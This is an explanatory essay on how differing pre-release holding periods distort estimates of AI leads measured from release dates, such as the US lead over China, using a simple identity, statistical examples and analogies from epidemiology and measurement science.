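# When different pre-release holding periods cancel out in estimates of AI leads

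## What does a lead measured from release dates compare?

A lead in artificial intelligence is how much earlier one developer, or one country's developers, reaches a level of capability than another. People quote such leads for the United States over China, and for models that companies keep on their own servers over models that anyone can download. Most estimates use release dates, because release is the only event in a model's history that outsiders can reliably see.

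A lead measured from release dates compares when developers reached the last stage of a process that begins with training. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Beijing company Moonshot first trains a model on a large body of text, trains it further to behave as a useful assistant, tests it, and lets its own staff use it. The company may then sell access to the model or publish its weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says internal use lasts weeks or months for the most advanced models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objects in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies develop models in secret and announce them only on release. Regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what those systems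 can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). So an outsider who wants to know who is ahead usually has only each model's release date.

Developers occasionally also publish the date when staff first had a version of a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Dating the capability by the announcement would place it about six weeks too late. A comparison of announcement dates would still give the correct lead if Anthropic's rivals also held their models back for six weeks, but not if they released them at once or waited half a year.

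### Definitions and the identity

A capability threshold is a chosen level of capability, such as a given score on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models). The leader is the developer that first has a model at or above the threshold, and the follower is the one that gets there later. Either can also be a group, such as all American developers. Each has an internal date, when it first has such a model, and a release date, when the public can first use one. The holding period, or hold, is the time from the internal date to the release date. The true lead is the time between the leader's and follower's internal dates, and the measured lead is the time between their release dates.

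The hold applies to a capability rather than a particular model, so a company can end it by releasing another equally able model, even if it never releases the first. A participant in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expects companies to work in roughly this way, training a large model, keeping it, and selling cheaper models derived from it. If the cheaper models fall short of the threshold, the hold continues. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" for systems available exclusively to the organisation that built them, and a hold lasts only while every model above the threshold is restricted in this way. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the phrase more widely, for any model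 that does sensitive work inside the company, including models that customers can also buy. Internal deployment in this wider sense can continue long after the hold ends.

Write T for the true lead, M for the measured lead, L for the leader's hold and F for the follower's hold. The relation between them takes four lines:

- leader's release date = leader's internal date + L
- follower's release date = follower's internal date + F
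- follower's release date − leader's release date = (follower's internal date − leader's internal date) − L + F
- M = T − L + F

The third line subtracts the first from the second, and the fourth names the two differences. Rearranging gives T = M + (L − F), so the true lead is the measured lead plus the hold difference, which is the leader's hold minus the follower's. This is true for any two developers and any threshold that both have reached with a released model, regardless of why they hold models or for how long.

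Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation for the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infection of the person they pass the disease to. Symptoms are easier to observe than infections, so epidemiologists record the serial interval, which runs from the first person's symptoms to the second person's. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, write each symptom date as an infection date plus an incubation period and subtract one date from the other. Lehtinen, Ashcroft and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *On the relationship between serial interval, infectiousness profile and generation time*, state the result as generation time = serial interval + the infector's incubation period − the infected person's incubation period. This is the identity above, with infection as the internal date, symptoms as the release and incubation as the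 hold.

A lead measured from release dates can differ from the true lead. Suppose the leader reaches the threshold internally on 1 January and the follower on 1 July, so the true lead is six months.

| Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Leader releases | Follower releases | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 April | 1 October | 6 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 1 June | 1 August | 2 months |
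| 1 month | 5 months | 1 February | 1 December | 10 months |

The companies' internal progress is identical in all three rows. When the holds are equal, the gap between release dates matches the true lead, whether both holds are three months or a year. In the middle row, the leader holds its model longer than the follower does, and the measured lead shrinks from six months to two. Someone who sees only the release dates cannot tell this case from one with a true lead of two months and equal holds.

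The measured lead can be negative. If the leader in the example holds for eight months and the follower for one, the follower releases on 1 August and the leader on 1 September, so the follower appears to be ahead. The true lead cannot be negative, because the leader is by definition whoever got there first. Lehtinen and colleagues note the same asymmetry in disease data, where serial intervals are sometimes negative but generation times never are.

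### Four quantities called "the lead"

Each developer has two dates, so there are several intervals between one developer and the other, and people call at least four of them "the lead".

Comparing one company's internal models with another's gives the true lead, T, which does not depend on how long either company holds its models before release. T is the relevant lead for predicting which company will first have a model good enough to speed up its own research, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to measure.

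A lead measured from release dates compares public models with public models. It equals T − L + F, so it depends on both holding periods, and it describes what customers can buy. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between American and Chinese models this way, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to models' results on many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and finds how long ago the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. The calculation uses only release dates, as does the group's comparison of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with closed ones. Published leads of this kind average roughly four to seven months.

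The gap between the leader's internal frontier and the public frontier is a different comparison. A frontier is the highest capability reached so far, either among all models (internal) or among released ones (public). Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* is concerned with this gap when it warns that internal systems may be significantly ahead of what the public can use. If the leader releases before the follower, the gap in time is the leader's hold, L, and doesn't depend on the follower's hold, F, or the true lead, T. If the follower releases first, the public gets the capability from the follower and the gap is T + F.

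Finally, someone may compare the leader's internal models with the follower's public ones. The time from the leader's internal date to the follower's public release is the true lead plus the follower's hold, T + F, which equals the measured lead plus the leader's hold, M + L. This interval limits how long a head start the leader can give others to prepare. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. If the leader keeps such a model from the public, the head start can last at most from its internal date until a rival publicly releases a comparable model.

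Applied to the invented example, with its true lead of six months, the four come out as follows.

| What is compared | Formula | Holds of 3 and 3 | Holds of 5 and 1 | Holds of 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal against internal | T | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Public against public | T − L + F | 6 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Leader's internal frontier against public frontier | L | 3 months | 5 months | 1 month |
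| Leader's internal models against follower's public models | T + F | 9 months | 7 months | 11 months |

Public debate mixes these definitions. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the former White House AI czar David Sacks put the U.S. lead over China at six to nine months. The range alone does not show which definition he was using. If both sides hold their models for three months before release, a true lead of six months is six months by two of the definitions and nine by another. In July 2026, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead gone, based on comparisons between released models.

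In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) disputed the benchmark reading and also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back their most capable models. The second objection could be right even if the benchmarks had shown a tie, because a leader that holds its models long enough before release can have a long true lead while its public models are only tied. The evidence for this objection is thin, though, because it presumes that newer models had finished training, and no published date confirms that.

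In the same essay, scaling01 could have dated Mythos Preview by its internal use in February or its announcement in April. scaling01 chose April, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the internal dates of the other models. Using February for Mythos Preview and release dates for the others would have mixed an internal date into a public comparison and added about six weeks to the result.

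### What the model takes for granted

The arithmetic is safe, but putting real models into it requires three assumptions, and each is an idealisation.

One assumption is that capability can be measured on a single scale, so that there is one date on which a developer reached the threshold. But a model can lead on one test and trail on another. By scaling01's account, Kimi K3 beat every other model on a test of building web pages, yet trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model seven months older, on the research-level mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Lags differ by scale even when one group measures them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months on ECI and about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks whose questions are private and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The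 identity applies on each of these scales separately, but it cannot combine several leads into one, so any single figure for the lead depends on the choice of scale.

The model also assumes that each event has a single clear date. AI models are released at intervals, and a follower's model seldom gets exactly the same score as an earlier one. Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models released a month apart, so scaling01's estimate of the gap changes by about a month depending on which one counts as the match. Epoch AI, comparing open and closed models, counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. It finds that requiring the open model to score strictly higher would lengthen the average gap from four months to six. Such choices can change a measured lead by as much as a real difference in holding periods.

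Internal dates are also ambiguous. The hold could start at any of several points, from the end of the main training run to the first day of staff use. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview throughout training and put an early version through a 24-hour review before staff used it widely. The scores in the system card mostly come from the final snapshot, so 24 February may be too early a start date for the capability they measure. The end of the hold is unclear too. The April announcement opened the model only to partners, which does not count as a release under the definition above. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as one of two configurations of a new model, and which scaling01 places within about one ECI point of Mythos Preview. The hold lasted fifteen weeks if it ended with that launch, or six if it ended with the April announcement.

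The remaining assumption, that the follower's progress does not depend on when the leader releases, may be wrong. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* recounts that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Followers may also train on a released model's outputs (distillation), which Anthropic says it has traced to Chinese companies. If the follower's progress is independent of the release, a longer hold by the leader shortens the measured lead and leaves the true lead unchanged. If it does depend on the release, each extra month of holding also delays the follower's internal date by up to a month. When the delay is a full month, the true lead grows and the measured lead stays the same.

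## Which distributions of holding periods leave the average measured lead correct?

Outsiders cannot work out the hold difference for a single threshold without internal dates. But most published leads are averages over many models, and an average can be correct even when every measured lead in it is wrong, as long as the errors cancel. To find when they cancel, we can model the holds as random. Each time the leader and the follower reach a threshold, their holds are drawn from some probability distribution over possible lengths.

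### Equal means

Write E[X] for the average value of X over many thresholds. Averaging both sides of the identity M = T − L + F gives

- E[M] = E[T] − E[L] + E[F]
- bias = E[M] − E[T] = E[F] − E[L]

The bias is the follower's mean hold minus the leader's, so the average measured lead is correct if and only if the two means are equal. This result requires only that the averages exist, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

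The average measured lead is too short if the leader holds its models longer on average, and too long if the follower does. The error equals the difference between the two mean holds, so if the leader's is five months and the follower's is two, the average measured lead is three months too short. The error is the same whether the true lead is four months or forty, so it matters much more for a short lead.

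The same pattern appears in simulated epidemics, where incubation periods correspond to holding periods. *On realized serial and generation intervals given control measures*, a simulation study of COVID-19, varied whether health services diagnosed infectious people a day before symptoms, when symptoms began, or later. In these simulations, the gap between the mean serial interval and the mean generation time followed the same trend as the gap between the mean incubation periods of infectors and the people they infected.

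The average measured lead is correct whenever the leader and follower have the same mean holding period, however else the distributions differ. Suppose the leader always holds models for three months, while the follower holds them for one month in 90% of cases and 21 months in the other 10%. Both means are three months. The measured lead is two months too short in 90% of cases and 18 months too long in the rest, so the errors average to zero.

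Correlation between the two companies' holds doesn't affect the average measured lead either. Suppose each company holds for two months or six, with equal probability. If they always choose the same length, every measured lead is correct. If they always choose opposite lengths, every measured lead is off by four months, but half are too long and half too short, so the average is still correct. The holds can also be related to the lead itself. For example, a company far ahead of its rivals may wait longer before releasing, or a release may speed up the follower. The formula for the bias still applies, with E[T] as the average of the leads that actually occurred.

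Epidemiologists rely on the same result when they use serial intervals in place of generation times. Britton and Scalia Tomba conclude that the two always have the same mean in the setting they study, but that the relation between their variances depends on how incubation and infectiousness are related. *Estimating the generation interval from the incidence rate* concludes that the substitution is reasonable only when the mean is what matters. The same restriction applies to AI leads, because a single measured lead can be far off even when the means are equal.

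### The median needs more than equal means

Published leads such as Epoch AI's four months for open-weight models are averages, but someone who wants to know the typical lead might prefer the median, because a few extreme cases hardly move it. Lévy (2008), in *Use of the median in physics and astronomy*, recommends the median for this reason when some of the data may be contaminated, but he points out that medians do not generally add up as means do. The median of F − L can therefore differ from the median of F minus the median of L, and it can differ from zero even when F and L have equal means.

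Even when the average measured lead is correct, the median can be wrong. Suppose the true lead is six months and the leader always holds for three. The follower's hold has an exponential distribution with a mean of three months, so its chance of ending in the next week is the same however long it has already lasted. The mean holds are equal, so the average measured lead is six months. But the median of an exponential distribution is only about 0.69 times its mean (the natural logarithm of 2). The follower's median hold is therefore 2.08 months, and the median measured lead is 5.08 months, which is 0.92 months too low. The follower holds for less than three months about 63% of the time, and in those cases the measured lead is too short by 1.75 months on average. In the other 37%, it is too long by three months on average. These errors cancel in the average, but the median is too low because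 the measured lead is too short more often than it is too long.

The median measured lead can also be right when the mean is wrong. Suppose the true lead is six months, the follower always holds for two months, and the leader's hold has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of two months and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm. About two thirds of the leader's holds then last between three weeks and five and a half months, and one in twenty lasts longer than ten months. Those few long holds raise the leader's mean hold to 3.3 months. Half of the measured leads are too long and half too short, so the median is correct at six months, but the mean is only 4.7 months.

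Holds are probably skewed in this way, because they cannot be shorter than zero and a safety problem or a shortage of computing power can make one much longer than usual. *Statnote 35*, a guide to statistics for biologists, notes that an always-positive quantity with a low mean and a lot of variation, such as the latent period of an infectious disease, usually has a long tail of high values. Limpert, Stahel and Abbt (2001), in *Log-normal Distributions across the Sciences*, explain that independent influences produce a bell curve when they add together and a lognormal distribution when they multiply. If a bad test result tends to double the time a company needs before release, instead of adding a set number of weeks, the lognormal is the better guess. This is an argument by analogy, and only data on actual holds could settle the question.

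Skewed holding periods can mislead anyone who checks a published lead by asking companies about their usual practice. If the leader and the follower both say they typically release after two months, that suggests their median holding periods are equal. The average measured lead could still be more than a month too short if the leader occasionally holds a model for a year.

### When both the mean and the median are right

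If the follower's hold F and the leader's hold L are independent and come from the same distribution, both measures stay correct, however skewed that distribution is. Swapping the two holds doesn't change their joint probabilities, so F − L has the same distribution as L − F. The follower's hold is as likely to exceed the leader's by four months as the leader's is to exceed the follower's by four months, and the difference is symmetric around zero. *Extracting information from random data* (2016) proves this symmetry in one line, and Lévy shows that the median difference must then be zero. The mean difference, if it exists, must be zero too.

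With a true lead of six months throughout, the examples compare as follows.

| Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Average measured lead | Median measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | Exponential, mean 3 | 6.0 months | 5.1 months |
| Lognormal, median 2, mean 3.3 | Always 2 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| Exponential, mean 3 | Exponential, mean 3, independent | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

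It is enough for the leader's and follower's holds to be exchangeable, even if they are not independent. Exchangeable means that any combination, such as two months for the leader and five for the follower, is exactly as likely as its reverse. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) shows that the difference within an exchangeable pair is symmetric around zero even when the quantities have no mean. Exchangeability is a useful condition for AI companies because their holds are unlikely to be independent. For example, a hacking incident that worries the whole industry could lengthen everyone's holds at once, but the pair would remain exchangeable as long as the incident affected the leader and the follower alike.

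If the companies' holds are related asymmetrically, the median measured lead can be wrong even when both companies' holds have the same distribution. Suppose three combinations are equally likely: the leader holds for one month and the follower for two, the leader for two and the follower for three, or the leader for three and the follower for one. Each company holds for one, two or three months equally often. But the follower's hold is one month longer in two of the three cases and two months shorter in the third, so the average error is zero and the median error is one month.

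Symmetric holds can also distort the median when the true lead varies between thresholds. Suppose the true lead is two months at 60% of thresholds and twelve months at the rest, so its median is two and its mean is six. Let both companies hold for one month or five, independently and with equal probability. The hold difference is symmetric, and the average measured lead is six months, which is correct. The median measured lead is also six months, three times the true median, because the holds lengthen enough of the two-month leads to shift the midpoint. So symmetric holds make the median reliable for a given true lead, but not for a skewed collection of leads. The mean is the safer summary of a collection.

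### Fresh draws and standing policies

So far, "on average" has meant an average over thresholds, with new holds at each one. This is reasonable if a company decides how long to hold each model on its merits. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held Mythos back for four months. A decision about one model is close to a fresh draw, since the next model may need two weeks or half a year, and the long and short holds average out over many models.

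A company may also have a standing practice that applies to every model it makes. Suppose the leader holds a model for a + u, where a is its usual hold and u is the deviation for that model, and the follower holds its model for b + v, defined in the same way. Both deviations average zero. The average error in the measured lead is then b − a plus the average of v − u. As the number of thresholds grows, the average of v − u shrinks towards zero, but b − a stays the same.

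This is why a claim that AI companies in general have similar holds does little to show that a particular estimate is correct. Suppose half of the companies always hold for one month and half for five, and these habits are unrelated to which companies are ahead. The average measured lead across many randomly chosen leaders and followers would be correct, because a leader that holds for five months would be paired with a follower that holds for one as often as the reverse. But in a study of just one pair, in which the leader holds for five months and the follower for one, every measured lead would be four months too short. Measuring that pair at twenty more thresholds wouldn't help, because each new lead would have the same error.

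Most of the leads that people argue about come from repeatedly comparing one pair, such as the United States and China, or closed and open-weight models. For the average measured lead to be correct, the two sides of that pair must have the same mean holding period. Evidence about other companies helps only as far as the pair resembles them. Assigning a single holding period to a group of companies is a separate complication.

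Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for this distinction. JCGM, the international committee that maintains them, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and says that a correction can compensate for it if its size is known. A constant difference in holding periods is therefore the easier of the two problems for anyone who knows its length and can add it back, but the harder one for an outsider who doesn't know it, because more data of the same kind will not reveal it.

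Some events lengthen the holding periods of several models at once. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei wrote that the pause would last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, and that it had pushed back some launches (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Ten leads measured in the months around such a pause are closer to one independent sample than to ten. The pause's effect could still average out over several years if rivals had pauses of similar length.

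Release dates give the correct average American lead over China only if companies in both countries hold models back for the same time on average. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese companies were going ahead with theirs. If that became the settled pattern, the American mean hold would be longer and release dates would understate the American lead. But the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That delay lengthens the follower's hold in a comparison of open-weight models, but not in a comparison of all public models if customers could already use GLM-5.3 through the company's own service.

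Companies with identical policies can still have different average holding periods. Suppose every company holds a model until it has safeguards against the new dangers the model brings. The leader meets those dangers first and has to invent the safeguards, while a follower may be able to copy them. Legal requirements can also make the averages differ. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A hold required by American law would cancel in a comparison of two American companies, but it would shorten the measured American lead over China unless China required the same.

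### Which cases enter the average

The way an analyst selects cases can also make the means unequal. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in epidemics. When infections are rising, people whose symptoms begin on a given day include many who were infected recently, because there are more recent infections, so their incubation periods are shorter than usual on average. The people they infect have ordinary incubation periods, so the means differ even though everyone's incubation period follows the same distribution. The choice of cases can have a large effect. In COVID-19 data from China outside Hubei province, Park and colleagues found that earlier estimates based on pooled serial intervals had put the reproduction number (how many people each case infects) too low by a factor of 2.0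 to 2.6.

An AI leader whose progress is accelerating could produce the same effect. Suppose the number of capability thresholds it passes each month doubles every four months, and it holds each capability for one month or five with equal probability. Its releases in any given month then include twice as many short holds as long ones, because it passed twice as many thresholds one month earlier as it did five months earlier. The mean hold among those releases is two and a third months, although the mean across all the capabilities it develops is three. An analyst who measures the time from those releases to the matching releases of a follower with a mean hold of three months will overstate the average lead by two thirds of a month.

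An average of Epoch AI's daily figures for American and Chinese models counts a model once for every day it remains the best Chinese one. For the average lead to be correct, the mean American and Chinese holding periods must therefore be equal when weighted by days. An unusual holding period for a model that stays the best for a long time can count for more than several ordinary ones.

An analyst can also go wrong by using release dates to decide which company leads. Suppose the true lead is one month and each company holds its model for one month or five, independently and with equal probability. The measured lead is −3 months a quarter of the time, 1 month half of the time and 5 months a quarter of the time, so it averages one month, which is correct. If the analyst calls whichever company released first the leader, the −3 becomes a lead of 3 months for the other company, and the average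 rises to two and a half months. The holding periods cancel only if the analyst treats the same company as the leader throughout and counts its lead as negative when the other company releases first.

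## If the holds cancel on average, how wrong can one measured lead be?

If two companies' holds are equal on average, the average measured lead is correct. But people often argue about a single lead, such as the time between one Chinese model and the American model it matches. The error in that lead is the difference between the two models' holds. Its likely size depends on how much each company's holds vary and whether the two companies' holds vary together.

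### The spread of the hold difference

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in months and easier to picture. If l and f are the amounts by which the two holds differ from their means at some threshold, the hold difference is l − f away from its own mean, and (l − f)² = l² + f² − 2lf. Averaging each term over many thresholds gives

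- Var(L − F) = Var(L) + Var(F) − 2 Cov(L, F)

The covariance, Cov(L, F), is the average of lf. It equals the correlation between the holds multiplied by their two standard deviations, and it is positive when the two companies tend to have long holds at the same thresholds. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the standard guide to measurement uncertainty, gives the general rule for combining uncertain quantities, under which a positive covariance makes a sum less certain and a difference more certain.

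Suppose each company's holds have a standard deviation of two months. If the holds are independent, the difference between two companies' holds has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8 months. Bland (2017) notes in *Errors of Measurement* that subtracting one medical reading from another likewise doubles the variance due to the measuring process. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a single measured lead is within 2.8 months of the true lead about two thirds of the time, and within 5.5 months 95% of the time. These errors are large compared with published leads, which average four to seven months.

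The error is smaller when the two holds are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and the standard deviation to two months. A rule that applies to both companies could produce such a correlation. Suppose every model must pass a government review of length R before release, and the leader then adds a delay u and the follower a delay v. The hold difference is (R + u) − (R + v) = u − v, so the review could last two weeks at one threshold and six months at another without affecting the measured lead. If R has a standard deviation of two months and u and v are independent with a standard deviation of one month each, the error has a standard deviation of 1.4 months. If the leader and the follower instead face separate reviews of unrelated length, the standard deviation is 3.2 months.

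A rule can also help by making each company's holds vary less. Suppose both companies would choose holds of one month or five with equal probability, and a law sets a minimum of three. Their holds are then three months or five, so the standard deviation of each falls from two months to one. Even if the holds remain independent, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2.8 months to 1.4.

Shared events correlate the two holds less than one might expect, because the leader and follower reach the same threshold at different times. A hacking scare that delays every release for two months adds to the leader's hold, L, but has passed by the time a follower six months behind has a comparable model. A rule tied to capability, such as extra tests for any model that can break into computer networks, applies to each company when it builds such a model. Holds are therefore more likely to be correlated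 under rules like this, or when the follower is close behind. Competition could even make the correlation negative, if a long hold by the leader tempts the follower to rush its own model out first. At a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the error rises to 3.5 months.

Shared errors also cancel when analysts compare capability scores. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimate the length of task each model completes half the time. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises the estimate for every model, so they trust the trend across models more than any one model's figure. To compare an open model with a closed one, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results, refits the index and compares the two scores within each resample. An error that raises both scores equally does not affect their order.

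### Naming the wrong leader

Release dates put the wrong company ahead when the leader's hold exceeds the other company's by more than the true lead, T. If the mean holds are equal and the hold difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation SD, the chance of this is the share of the curve more than T / SD standard deviations below its centre. For a true lead of two months and independent holds, SD is 2.8 months, so T / SD is 0.71 and the chance is about 24%. If the holds have a correlation of 0.5, SD is 2 months, so T / SD is 1 and the chance falls to about 16%.

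In the table, each company's holds have a standard deviation of two months.

| Correlation between holds | SD of hold difference | Wrong order, true lead 2 months | True lead 4 months | True lead 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 months | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| 0 | 2.8 months | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 months | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 months | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The bell curve is an approximation, because it allows holds shorter than zero. If the two holds are independent and exponential, each with a mean and standard deviation of two months, the chance of measuring the wrong order at a true lead of two months is 18%, rather than the bell curve's 24%. At a true lead of eight months it is 0.9% rather than 0.2%. So long-tailed holds can make reversals rarer in a close race and more common when the leader is far ahead.

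Release order is therefore weak evidence about close competitors. If one American company is two weeks ahead of another and their holds are independent, the release order is wrong 43% of the time. Release order is much more reliable for comparing the United States and China. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 to late 2025, the measured American lead never fell below four months. A Chinese company could have been ahead at any point in that period only if it had held its model at least four months longer than its American rival.

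### What averaging removes and what it leaves

If each hold is drawn independently, the standard deviation of the average error is 2.8 months divided by the square root of the number of thresholds. Averaging over more thresholds does not reduce the error caused by a difference between the two companies' standing policies.

Suppose half of the variance in each company's holds comes from its policy and half from model-to-model scatter. The difference between two companies' holds then has a variance of 4 from policies and 4 from scatter. For one pair of companies measured at n thresholds, the variance of the average error is 4 + 4/n.

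| Thresholds measured | SD of average error, all fresh draws | SD of average error, half the variance from policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 1.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 20 | 0.6 months | 2.0 months |
| 100 | 0.3 months | 2.0 months |

After twenty thresholds, an analyst who treats the holds as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.6 months, when the correct figure is 2 months. JCGM gives an example of the same mistake. A laboratory calibrates ten resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for their total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because all ten resistors share the reference's error.

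For a particular pair, the measured lead can be precise but wrong. Suppose the true lead is always six months, the leader usually holds for four months and the follower for two, and the scatter is as above. The average measured lead over twenty thresholds will be close to four months, with a standard deviation of 0.45 months due to scatter. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 3.1 to 4.9 months, well short of the true lead.

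Averaging over different pairs of companies reduces the part of the error that comes from company policy. With ten unrelated pairs measured at two thresholds each, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.8 months, compared with 2.0 months for one pair measured at twenty thresholds.

There can also be less independent evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. If an analyst compares one leading model with five followers' models, the leader's hold affects all five measured leads. With independent holds, the average error has a variance of 4 + 4/5 and a standard deviation of 2.2 months. If each comparison used a different leader, the standard deviation would be 1.3 months. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models covers 148 days, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, but it contains far fewer than 148 independent measurements, because a model usually stays the best open one for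 weeks.

### Unusually long leads are partly timing

When someone singles out a measured lead because it is unusually long, the true lead is probably shorter, even if measured leads have no bias on average. This is regression toward the mean. Suppose true leads vary around six months with a standard deviation of two, and the hold difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two, unrelated to the true lead. Measured leads then also average six months, but their variance is 4 + 4 = 8. Only half of that variance comes from true leads, so if both quantities follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true lead keeps half of the measured lead's distance from the average:

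- expected true lead = 6 + ½ × (measured lead − 6)

A measured lead of ten months implies a true lead of about eight, give or take 1.4, with a 92% chance of being below ten. The true lead is probably smaller than the measured one because moderate leads are more common than extreme ones. A measured lead of ten could be a true lead of eight that the holds lengthened by two months, or a true lead of twelve that they shortened by two. The holds are equally likely to do either, but a true lead of eight is about 55 times as likely as one of twelve.

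The same calculation can estimate the true lead from a measured one. On these invented numbers, a measured lead of two months implies a true lead of about four. A measured lead of zero would still have implied a true lead of about three months in July 2026, when Axios declared that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead.

Bland shows regression to the mean with the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two observers. The average was about 73 beats a minute. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66.2 on the second. Likewise, students whose second reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 65 on the first. The students' pulses had not changed systematically, but many of the low readings were low partly by chance. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, the effect is stronger when measurement error is larger and when researchers select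 cases for follow-up by their first reading.

The correction depends on how much holds vary. If the two companies' holds are independent, with a standard deviation of two months each, the difference between them has a variance of 8, and the corrected estimate is only a third as far from the average as the measured lead. A measured lead of ten months then implies a true lead of 7.3 months. Medical statisticians use the same kind of correction. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods for health studies, describes several formulas that move an observed value towards the population mean.

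The longest American lead over China in Epoch AI's data was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. The average lead over the whole period was seven months. If the spreads in the example applied here, the expected true lead would be 10.5 months rather than the measured 14. That is only a starting guess for someone who knows nothing about how long either developer held its model. Evidence that OpenAI held GPT-4 for longer than the Chinese developer held its model would override the guess, because the true lead would then be more than 14 months.

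The analyst also has to choose which average to pull the measured lead towards. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The midpoints are 5.5 and 8 months. If the measured lead and the average each get half the weight, a measured lead of ten months implies a true lead of 7.8 months using the more recent midpoint and nine using the older one.

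A second measurement is a good check on a surprising lead. Bland advises researchers who select people by one reading to analyze a different reading. For AI leads, that means measuring the same two companies at another threshold. If scatter produced the surprising lead, the second lead will tend to be closer to the average, but if the companies' standing policies produced it, the second lead will contain the same error.

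### When the leader holds longer because it is far ahead

So far we have assumed that the hold difference is unrelated to the true lead. Statisticians call this classical measurement error, and *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that it makes observed values more variable than true ones. AI leads may not fit that model, because a company far ahead of its rivals loses few customers by waiting and so has time for more testing, while a company with a rival close behind has a reason to release quickly.

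Suppose the follower always holds for three months, and the leader holds for three months plus half the amount by which its true lead exceeds six months.

| True lead | Leader's hold | Follower's hold | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10 months | 5 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| 14 months | 7 months | 3 months | 10 months |

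If true leads average six months, the average measured lead is correct. But leads above six months look smaller than they are, leads below six months look larger, and a four-month change in the true lead appears as a two-month change. In general, if the leader's hold grows by k months for each extra month of true lead, the measured lead grows by 1 − k months.

When k is 1, the measured lead is the same whatever the true lead. For example, if the leader kept its model private until two weeks before a rival released an equal one, the measured lead would be two weeks whether the true lead was one month or two years. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models, partly because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

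A follower far behind may release quickly by copying others' safeguards, which also makes a large lead look smaller. Or it may decide that a model so far behind isn't worth releasing and wait for a better one, which lengthens its hold and makes a large lead look larger.

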